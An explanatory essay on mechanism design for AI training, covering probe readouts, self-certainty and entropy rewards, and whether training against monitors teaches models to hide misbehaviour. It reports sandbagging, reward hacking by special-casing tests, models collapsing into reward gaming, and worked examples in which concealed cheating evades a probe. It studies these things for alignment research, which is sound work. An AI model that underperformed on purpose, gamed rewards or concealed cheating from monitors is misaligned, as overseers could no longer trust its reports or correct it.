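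Looking at how often evidence turns up may not help either. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, describe a plaintiff who wants the largest possible award. She has a certain document 60% of the time if her damages are medium, but only 40% of the time if they are high. With medium damages, she can match the frequency for high damages by showing the document in only two thirds of the cases where she has it, since 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4. She can't do this if high damages sometimes produce a second document that medium damages never do, because she can't reproduce that document's frequency, however low it is.

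### AI agents with private types

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI. An AI agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and what it knows. The designer asks the agent for a report, for instance through an evaluation, and uses it to set rewards or permissions. The agent then acts. The rules therefore have to deter the agent from misreporting its type and then disobeying the instructions it receives.

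The main assumption is that an agent can hide capabilities but can't fake them. A capable model can fail an evaluation on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model can't pass one that requires capabilities it lacks. A second assumption is that imitation is transitive, so the revelation principle holds.

In the sandbagging example, the designer wants the AI's action to match some fact about the world, while a biased AI prefers to miss by a certain amount. If more capable models are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew each model's capability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, evaluations are useless, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions. This is because the designer would like to restrict the capable models most, but those models can then pretend to be weak, a problem similar to the dean's.

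These results assume that a model chooses its answers strategically. Bergemann and colleagues say that "preferences" may be only shorthand for coherent behaviour. They also point out that an AI is easier to reward than a human agent, because its rewards need not cost anything and have no upper limit. The $10 fine for a failed piano test would therefore be no obstacle.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, studies long-term relationships in which an agent's type can change and the results of one evaluation affect what the agent may do later. Tian separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can back up, from monitoring, which produces evidence about the agent's type or behaviour. More informative monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it finds isn't always best, because how the designer uses the information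 changes how the agent acts.

### What a probe reading proves

We can also treat readouts of trained models as evidence, though this is an interpretation and not a theorem from any of these papers. Like the house deed, a low score from the probe on the Roman numeral agent proves only that the agent is of a type that can produce a low score. Suppose half of all agents write general programs and half special-case the tests. Suppose also that 90% of the first group score low, but only 10% of the second group do. An agent that scores low then has a 90% chance of being one that writes general programs. If 90% of the special-casing agents also scored low, that chance would be 50%, the same as before the developer ran the probe.

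Agents that write general programs gain nothing by imitating ones that special-case, so it doesn't matter if they can. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) uses the same idea to work out how little a designer has to verify. The designer needs to detect a false report only if the agent would gain from making it.

The comparison with hard evidence is inexact. The developer records activations without asking the agent, which is monitoring in Tian's terms. The agent can't stay silent, so unravelling doesn't apply. A reasoning trace is closer to voluntary disclosure because the model writes it and can leave things out, but unlike hard evidence, it can contain false statements.

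A developer may also have more use for bad news than the dean does. If a model admits in its trace that it special-cased the tests, the developer can write better tests, so it might be worth rewarding an admission more than silence. But this would also reward models for doing things they can then admit to.

The most important difference is that standard theory treats who can imitate whom as fixed. The lender's choice of rule doesn't change how far an applicant can improve their record, but training changes an agent's weights, which can change the readings it can produce. The lender kept A out by accepting only reports of C, because A could look one grade better than it was but not two. A developer might similarly set a probe threshold so strict that no special-casing agent can meet it at first. But each round of training starts from the weights the last round produced. If each round improves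 the reading by one grade while the agent goes on special-casing, an agent that starts at A will look like C after two rounds.

Some economic models let agents influence the evidence they will have. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (2026), Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman study agents who search for evidence or take actions that generate it. Their survey also describes a manager who secretly chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The manager wants a high share price and may later be able to prove how the project turned out. If investors expect the safe project, they will value the firm at 4 when they hear nothing. The manager then gains by choosing the risky project, because he can reveal a 6 and hide a 0. Rewarding evidence changes which project the manager chooses, and in this case it lowers the firm's expected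 value.

A developer, unlike the lender, wants to change the agent's type. The developer penalises high probe scores to turn agents that special-case into agents that write general programs. Whether this works depends partly on Perez-Richet and Skreta's cost of faking, which here is the reward an agent would lose by special-casing while keeping its score low. A low score remains good evidence if hiding the shortcut makes the agent fail the tests, but it soon becomes weak evidence if the agent can hide the shortcut and lose almost no reward.

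Training could also improve the agents while making the probe uninformative. Suppose the share of agents that write general programs rises from 50% to 80%, but 90% of the agents that still special-case the tests now score low on the probe, the same rate as among agents that write general programs. An agent then has an 80% chance of writing general programs whether its score is low or high, so the probe can no longer show which agents still special-case the tests.

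## What happens when an internal quantity is itself what is paid for?

The developer of the Roman numeral agent penalises a high probe score because it suggests that the agent special-cased the tests. Other payoffs depend on an internal quantity that isn't a sign of hidden misconduct. Game theorists have reduced a program's payoff for the computation it uses, and AI developers have penalised networks for their weights and rewarded language models for being confident. Sometimes whoever sets the payoff cares about the quantity itself, as when they want lower computing costs, but more often they want something else and expect a change in the quantity to bring it about.

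### Charging for computation

Suppose you see a long odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give up. A correct answer earns you $2, a wrong one costs you $1,000, and giving up earns you $1. In ordinary game theory, which ignores the effort of computation, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that most people would take the $1 if the number were long enough, because the extra dollar would not be worth the effort.

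In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein introduced penalties for internal complexity into repeated games. In his model, as Halpern and Pass describe it, each player chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The payoff depends on the automaton's moves and its number of states. This makes the payoff implementation-dependent, since an automaton with a redundant state receives a lower payoff than one that behaves identically without it.

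Penalizing an automaton for each state it has can also remove a useful threat. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the opponent's last move. An automaton whose action depends only on its current state needs two states to play tit for tat, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When two of these automata meet, neither ever enters the defecting state. However small the penalty, a player therefore does better with a one-state automaton that always cooperates. But then the other player does better by always defecting.

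Halpern and Pass let players choose any computer program, and the penalty for using it can depend on its running time, memory or length. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each −3. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Both players know that there are N rounds, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, but a penalty for memory makes tit for tat stable.

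Here each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Without a penalty for memory, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns 2δ^N more than playing tit for tat, but the program has to remember how many rounds have passed. If the penalty for using memory is at least 2δ^N, δ is between ½ and 1, and there are more than two rounds, then tit for tat is a best reply to itself. With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, a penalty of 0.25 is enough. So a penalty for complexity can support cooperation or undermine it, depending on what counts as complexity.

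Some charges leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium without charges is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Suppose players are charged 1 for a program that always plays the same move and 2 for a program that randomises. If both randomise evenly, each gets 0 − 2 = −2. Either could do better by always playing rock, which still breaks even on average but is charged only 1, for a payoff of −1. The opponent would then switch to paper and get 1 − 1 = 0, the first player would switch to scissors, and so on.

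The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Before charges, a randomising program earns the average of what its moves would earn separately, so a program that always plays the best of those moves earns at least as much and is charged less. So no equilibrium can include a randomising program. If both programs are predictable, at least one player can gain by switching to the move that beats the other player's.

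The equilibrium can disappear even when some randomising is free. Suppose computation lowers a program's payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't give each move a probability of exactly one third, so some fixed move beats it on average. A program that keeps tossing until it has exact thirds will occasionally run past 10,000 steps and lose some payoff. But the imbalance after 10,000 tosses is tiny, so the players can get extremely close to an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists, under some technical conditions, if randomising is free.

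The revelation principle can fail too, because players may lose more than they gain by reporting everything they know. In one example, two players each hold a long string of bits, and the strings either match completely or agree in at most k places. The players are rewarded for working out which, but only if they send fewer than k + 2 bits. They can do this by sending their first k + 1 bits to a mediator, but no mediator can make it worthwhile to send the full string.

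Charges for computation can explain almost any behaviour, because for any strategy that a program can carry out, we can charge every other strategy so much that this one is always best. An explanation based on computing costs therefore needs evidence that the costs are real. Halpern and Pass suggest giving people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If they then cooperate less, that would suggest keeping count was costly for them.

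### Penalising weights

A developer can also charge a neural network for its weights by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty can depend on their size or on how many of them aren't zero. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and their weights have to add up to 2:

| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
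| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A penalty on squared weights favours spreading a given total over many small weights, while a penalty on the number of nonzero weights favours concentrating it in a few large ones. A penalty on absolute values is the same in both cases.

Rescaling a network's hidden units can often reduce some of these penalties without changing the output. If a unit has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1, halving the first and doubling the second lowers the sum of squares from 17 to 8. This doesn't help a developer who hoped that smaller weights would give a simpler function. Rescaling can't lower a penalty on the number of nonzero weights.

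In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of nonzero weights in language models to make the models easier to understand. They trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. Because this is a strict limit rather than a penalty, a model can't keep more nonzero weights in exchange for better predictions.

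To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they replaced as many activations as possible with their average values to find the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task well. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

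The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. An early layer detects that a string has opened and records which kind of mark opened it. A later attention head copies that record from the opening position, so the model can close the string with the matching mark. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the circuit is understood than its size alone.

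But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

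They also say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and checked them by hand, spending about a day on each. In more complex tasks, the model still spread some concepts over several units that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) further supports the method. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

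### Rewarding confidence

Language models tend to be more confident when they are right. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, therefore trained models on mathematics problems with confidence as the only reward, and never told them whether their answers were correct. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between a uniform distribution U and the model's probabilities p for the next token:

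self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/(n·V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the length of the response, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. Another measure is entropy, −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, which is low when the model is confident. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures at a single position would be:

| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
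|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Both measures use only the model's output probabilities and don't require reading activations. So if the action is everything the model writes, these rewards are policy-dependent, like the penalty for moving away from a starting model.

In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions with above-average self-certainty more likely. They compared this with training that rewarded correct answers. Both used the same 7,500 competition problems, and these are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent:

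| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Rewarding correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Rewarding self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty did nearly as well on mathematics and better on code, though neither kind of training included code. Random rewards made the model much worse, so the improvement depended on what was rewarded.

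In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed models trained with 60,000 labelled examples. They also improved a larger model without training it, by adjusting its output probabilities to reduce entropy as it answered. They conclude that many models already have reasoning abilities that greater confidence brings out.

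Results from very short training support this. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example, which can't teach a model much mathematics.

Some of the improvement is just better formatting. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-3B on about 500 competition problems. It answered 291 correctly before training and 289 after 20 steps, but the number of those answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288.

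### When the gains disappear

Zhang and colleagues kept training with self-certainty, and most of their models got worse. These are scores on the competition problems, in per cent:

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

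The instruct model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had little to gain from better formatting and got worse from the start. The model with extra mathematics training kept improving. With entropy rewards, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on these problems over 80 steps, but on a harder competition it rose from 50% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rewarding a model's confidence first removes excessive doubt and then useful doubt. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" tend to come where the model is uncertain how to continue, so the reward makes them rarer. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it gave the correct answer promptly. After 80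 steps, it added the terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

Zhao and colleagues report that when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty, performance stayed near its peak for two passes through the data, or more than 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, problems and reward but saw a decline after 20 steps. The cause of the difference isn't clear, but the method seems sensitive to its settings. When Zhao and colleagues moved to larger models, their original setup failed almost immediately, and they had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate.

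Another method rewards agreement between a model's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to those that reached the most common answer. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On the largest set of problems, it performed about as well as training on correct answers until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, when accuracy collapsed and the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

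This reward creates a Newcomblike environment, because the payoff for an answer depends on how likely the model is to give it. If the model always gives the same answer to a problem, any other answer would earn 0, so the policy is ratifiable whether the answer is right or wrong. At first the most common answer is often correct, so the reward often favors correct answers. But as Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving the same response to every problem also earns the maximum reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics.

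A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going very well. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that rising internal rewards can hide several kinds of failure, and calls for evidence independent of the training loop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. This works, but it requires some of the labels the method was meant to avoid.

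Changing which model does the scoring can also help, though the evidence on which to use is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to add an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead attributes collapse to rewards that come from the current model, and reports more stable training after separating the reward from that model and comparing different views of the data.

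### How the failures differ

Curiosity rewards, an older type, reward an agent for surprise instead of confidence. The agent is rewarded when it fails to predict what happens next, which encourages it to explore places it hasn't yet learned about. The standard failure is known as the noisy television problem. If a maze contains a screen showing random static, the agent may stop and watch it indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict the next image and its prediction error stays high even though there is nothing left to learn.

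Confidence rewards can fail in the opposite way, by making the model's output too predictable. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for low entropy, and after a few updates it produced the same character regardless of the prompt. Repetitive text has low entropy, and this model already repeated itself often.

The reward formula determines how training goes wrong. The entropy reward covers every token, so the whole response becomes repetitive. The agreement reward covers only the final answer, so the text before it can turn into nonsense. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the total log-probability of a response. Each extra token can only lower this total, so responses became very short. When they divided the total by the length, responses became too long. In all these cases, the model increased the measured quantity without getting better at mathematics.

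A penalty on computation targets exactly what the designer wants if the goal is to save computation. A gap between the measured quantity and the goal appears when the designer wants the saving to bring something else, such as a strategy that people can understand. Sparse weights are an intermediate case, because the zeroed weights really are zero but a model with few connections can still be hard to read.

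How a quantity enters training also matters. When Zhao and colleagues made self-certainty part of the loss, so that training increased it directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Using self-certainty only to choose between complete solutions was more stable.

Rewarding confidence may be most useful as preparation for rewarding correct answers. Averaging the two training signals gave Qwen2.5-3B 63.2% on the competition problems, slightly below the 63.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. But one pass through the data rewarding self-certainty, followed by one rewarding correct answers, gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes rewarding correct answers.

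## Where does training pressure go when a readout enters the reward?

The developer of the Roman numeral agent can penalise the probe's score in two ways. One is to record each attempt's score and subtract it from that attempt's reward. The other is to add the score to the loss, so that training calculates which weight changes would lower it. The penalty is the same number in both cases, but the two methods change the agent differently.

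### Two parts of the gradient

Let y be everything the agent writes in one attempt, R(y) the task reward and s(y, θ) the probe's score. The score depends on the weights θ as well as on the text, because two networks can write the same text with different activations. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the developer wants to maximise the average payoff

J(θ) = E[R(y) − λ·s(y, θ)]

over attempts that the agent produces with probability π(y). A change to the weights can affect this average by making some attempts more likely, or by changing the score that a given attempt gets. The gradient ∇J, which is the direction in which J rises fastest, therefore has two parts:

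∇J = Σ (R − λs)·∇π(y) − λ·Σ π(y)·∇s(y, θ)

Since ∇π = π·∇log π, both sums are averages over the agent's own attempts:

∇J = E[(R − λs)·∇log π(y)] − λ·E[∇s(y, θ)]

The behaviour term, E[(R − λs)·∇log π(y)], makes attempts with high payoffs more likely. The internals term, −λ·E[∇s(y, θ)], changes the network so that s is lower for the same attempts. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this split for any average where the same parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity averaged.

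Ordinary policy-gradient training uses only the behaviour term. It treats each recorded score as a fixed number, so the readout can be anything that produces a score, including a human inspector. A penalty in the loss adds the internals term, which requires a differentiable readout, such as a probe. Schulman and colleagues note that gradient estimates based on sampled values alone tend to be noisier, so a penalty in the loss will often lower the score faster.

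Some small changes to the weights, such as a slight rotation of the residual stream, leave the probability of every text the same. Because log π doesn't change, the behaviour term doesn't push the weights toward such a change, however much it would lower the score. The internals term does push toward changes that lower the score. For a probe that computes w·h + b, this term moves the activations h directly against w, and the agent can go on writing the same programs.

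Newcomb's problem gives a check with numbers, since a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p.

- With the contents of the boxes held fixed, two-boxing pays 5 more, so raising p changes this at a rate of −5.
- With the probabilities held fixed, the fuller opaque box adds 10p + 10(1 − p) = +10.

Chen and Huang's algorithm measures the true slope, which is the sum, +5. A learner that uses only the −5 loses money. With a probe, the developer may prefer to leave out the second part, because that part lowers the score without improving the program.

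### Honest, open and concealed cheating

Leaving out the internals term doesn't remove the incentive to fool the probe. Suppose the Roman numeral agent can write an honest, general program, special-case the tests openly, or special-case them in a way the probe mostly misses. Honest programs sometimes fail, so they earn less on average.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Probe score | Payoff | Payoff at λ = 0.6 | Payoff at λ = 5 |
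|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0.4 | −4 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1λ | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Honesty earns more reward than open cheating once λ exceeds 0.4, but it earns more than concealed cheating only when λ exceeds 4. When the penalty is between these values, concealed cheating earns the most.

How soon the agent gets there depends on where it starts. A simple model of training is the exponential-weights update. At every step, it multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(η · payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient, a common variant of policy gradient, takes this form when the agent stores a separate number for each action.

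Say the agent starts out honest 60% of the time, cheats openly 39.9% of the time and conceals its cheating 0.1% of the time, so concealment is 600 times rarer than honesty. At λ = 0.6 its payoff is higher by 0.34. After t units of training (the step size times the number of steps), the ratio of concealment to honesty is e^(0.34t)/600, which reaches 1 at

t = ln 600 / 0.34 ≈ 19

| Units of training | Honest | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Average probe score |
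|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.5% | 60% | 0.06 |
| 30 | 2% | under 0.01% | 98% | 0.10 |

For the first ten units, the penalty works as intended. Then the agent gets steadily worse, but the average probe score stays far below where it began, so a developer who watched only the probe would see little sign of trouble.

If the agent never conceals its cheating, training can't reinforce concealment. Each update multiplies each behaviour's probability by a positive number, so, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes, the set of behaviours with nonzero probability stays the same at every finite step. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "never" here means that no attempt during training contains concealment.

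When the penalty is in the loss, concealment doesn't have to occur first. The internals term can lower the score of open cheating from 1 to 0.1 without changing the program, which raises the payoff for open cheating from 0.4 to 0.94.

### What changes the outcome

Making concealment rarer at the start delays it less than one might expect. If it began 600,000 times rarer than honesty instead of 600 times, it would catch up after 39 units instead of 19. (Ordinary policy gradient, applied to the same three behaviours, would give a rare behaviour a slower start, because it adjusts each one in proportion to how often it occurs.)

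A penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop the process. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(payoff/β). Exponential weights reach the same policy after 1/β units. At β = 0.1, the agent would settle at the ten-unit row of the table, 88% honest, and stay there however long training continued. At β = 0.03, it would settle a little past the last row.

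A stronger readout changes which behaviour has the highest payoff. If the readout gave concealed cheating a score of 0.7 instead of 0.1, the payoff for cheating at λ = 0.6 would be 0.58, and honesty would have the higher payoff. The developer could also add a second readout with different blind spots. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from April 2026, suggests that behaviour which escapes several diverse readouts at once may be very hard to learn.

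Raising λ instead works only if the readout scores honest work lower than concealed cheating. If the honest programs also scored 0.1, the penalty would take the same amount from both, and no λ would make honesty best. λ has to exceed the gap in task reward divided by the gap in score, which here is 0.4/0.1 = 4. A smaller gap in task reward lowers this threshold. If honest programs earned 0.95, any λ above 0.5 would be enough.

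In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) expects gradient descent to find whichever way of getting reward is easiest to learn. The readout therefore has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but when honest work does nearly as well, the readout only has to be harder to break than honesty is to learn.

### Does withholding the gradient protect the probe?

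Writers on the forum LessWrong disagree about this. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from July 2026, distinguishes direct from indirect pressure to fool a probe. It argues that if the score enters only through the reward, no gradient passes through the probe, so training doesn't teach the agent to write the same text with different activations. The agent can evade the probe only by changing what it writes. The post doesn't treat this as a guarantee, because models have learned to fool monitors that read the reasoning trace, even though developers don't pass gradients through those monitors either.

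*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) argues that if a model makes 32 attempts and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking, training will mostly reinforce honest attempts, because very few of the other 16 will be hacks that the probe missed. If the penalty is in the loss instead, training can lower it by shifting the one direction in the activations that the probe reads. That is much easier than rebuilding everything that produces the habit of cheating, which is probably spread over much of the network.

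The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning was designed to reach goals that have no usable gradient. Evading the probe still earns the most reward, so withholding the gradient may only slow the search. Even if just one attempt in 10,000 cheats undetected, a long training run will contain many such attempts. A commenter on Nanda's post expects putting the probe in the reward to do more damage than training through it with gradients, because gradients will most likely break only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might select a habit of thinking that fools other probes too. Nanda replied that he would rather find out by experiment.

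The three-behaviour example shows how both sides could be right at different times. At the start, only 1 in 600 of the low-scoring attempts is concealed cheating, so training reinforces honesty, as the March post predicts. After ten units the share is about 1 in 21, and after twenty it is a majority. The probe hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the cheating the probe could detect. The March post describes only the first attempts in training. It also concedes that the argument probably fails if a superintelligent model reasons about how to subvert the probe, since such a model could produce concealed attempts on purpose instead of by chance.

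### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe keeps the same weights while the agent changes. If the agent evades it by shifting its activations, the developer can probably fit a new probe to the finished agent, because the information is still there in another direction. The developer can instead refit the probe during training, say every 100 steps. A simple shift then gains the agent very little, because the refitted probe detects the information in its new direction.

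Nanda worries more about retrained probes, even though he expects them to be more effective in training. The agent can permanently escape them only by representing the behaviour in a way that no probe of that kind can read, which also prevents the developer from fitting a new one afterwards. A commenter objected that an agent that has moved its representation to where a new probe can still read it will probably make the same sort of move next time. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on readability itself and would eventually destroy it. He thinks the danger is smaller if the score affects training only through the reward.

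Another proposal, from a commenter on a different post, is to refit the probe inside the loss calculation. The gradient would then account for how the probe would adapt to each change in the activations, so the agent couldn't gain by simply shifting the activations. It could still gain by spreading the information over several layers in a form that a linear probe can't read. The commenter suspects that training would seldom find this strategy, but reports no test.

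A developer can also have the probe read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the agent's text, as Prasad and colleagues did. The score then depends only on y, so ∇s is zero and the internals term disappears. Changes inside the agent can't affect its score unless they change what it writes. However, the probe no longer reads the computation that produced the program, and an agent can still fool it by writing misleading text.

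### Shared weights

Training on reward alone can still change the activations that a probe reads. Making one attempt more likely requires changing weights that the agent also uses to compute its activations on every other attempt. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes this as a side effect, since no part of the gradient directly targets the probe. But if some way of writing happens to produce activations that score low, the penalty makes the agent more likely to write that way.

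The same thing can happen to a reasoning trace that nobody grades. Let c be the trace and a the answer that follows it. The probability of the whole attempt splits as

log π(c, a) = log π(c) + log π(a | c)

If the developer penalises bad-looking answers, the behaviour term multiplies that penalty by the gradients of both the trace and the answer, so the penalty also changes which traces the model writes. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces them together. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies this as one of two ways that training on answers can hide problems in the trace. The other is generalisation, where a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking traces.

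*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a shorter account of the same work, proposes a remedy for each. The developer deletes the term in which the penalty on the answer multiplies ∇log π(c), to stop safe-looking traces from earning credit for the answers. To limit generalisation, separate models that share no weights write the trace and the answer.

### Byrnes's proposal

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) proposes a more thorough separation. He thinks that training a language model against a readout in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, but that the human brain does something similar without the bad results. We can feel distress because we believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to something inside the brain's learned model of the world.

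In Byrnes's simplified picture, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It improves beliefs by predicting what happens, and it uses rewards to train desires, which score each thought or plan. A readout of the beliefs could therefore affect the reward, and because the reward would change only the desires, training would have no direct way to make the beliefs harder to read.

Byrnes's proposal rules out more than a reward-only penalty does, because reward updates wouldn't change the weights that produce the activations. Leaving the internals term out of the reward stops training from directly optimising the probe's readout, but the behaviour term still changes those weights.

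Byrnes published the post in February 2026 and added a correction on February 13. Suppose the beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the readout and one that doesn't. Learning to predict won't create the undetected plan or favour it. But if the system happens to try that plan, reward will make it more likely to try it again. A plan that only partly avoids the readout could earn a little more reward than the others, and the system might improve on it step by step. This is concealed cheating from the example above, and separating desires from beliefs doesn't change its payoff. Byrnes still considers the approach much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because reward can't directly build an undetected plan that the beliefs don't already contain.

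Language models have no known division of this kind. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to create one, so that rewards from a readout update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that nobody knows whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without losing performance.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. The network computes its output as usual, but when training works backwards to update the weights, a mask that depends on the example blocks the update in chosen places. In one test, the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder given only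 the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but not the others.

Routing a few examples can also capture related material, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. Unrouted words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that dimension. Routing the misbehaviour that an imperfect readout detects might therefore also capture some that it misses.

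Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this on reward hacking. They added two sets of new neurons, called the retain and forget adapters, to a language model and froze the original weights. When a monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it. Both learn from all other attempts. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

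The monitor never changes the reward. In the three-behaviour example, open and concealed cheating both earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the concealed kind, and the ratio between them stays at 399 to 1. The agent learns to cheat openly, and the developer then tries to remove the part of the network that learned it.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equaled a target. It returned a solution and a test, and it earned the full reward if its solution passed its own test. The monitor was a simple rule applied to the text, not a probe, and it caught only attempts that replaced the test with one that always passes.

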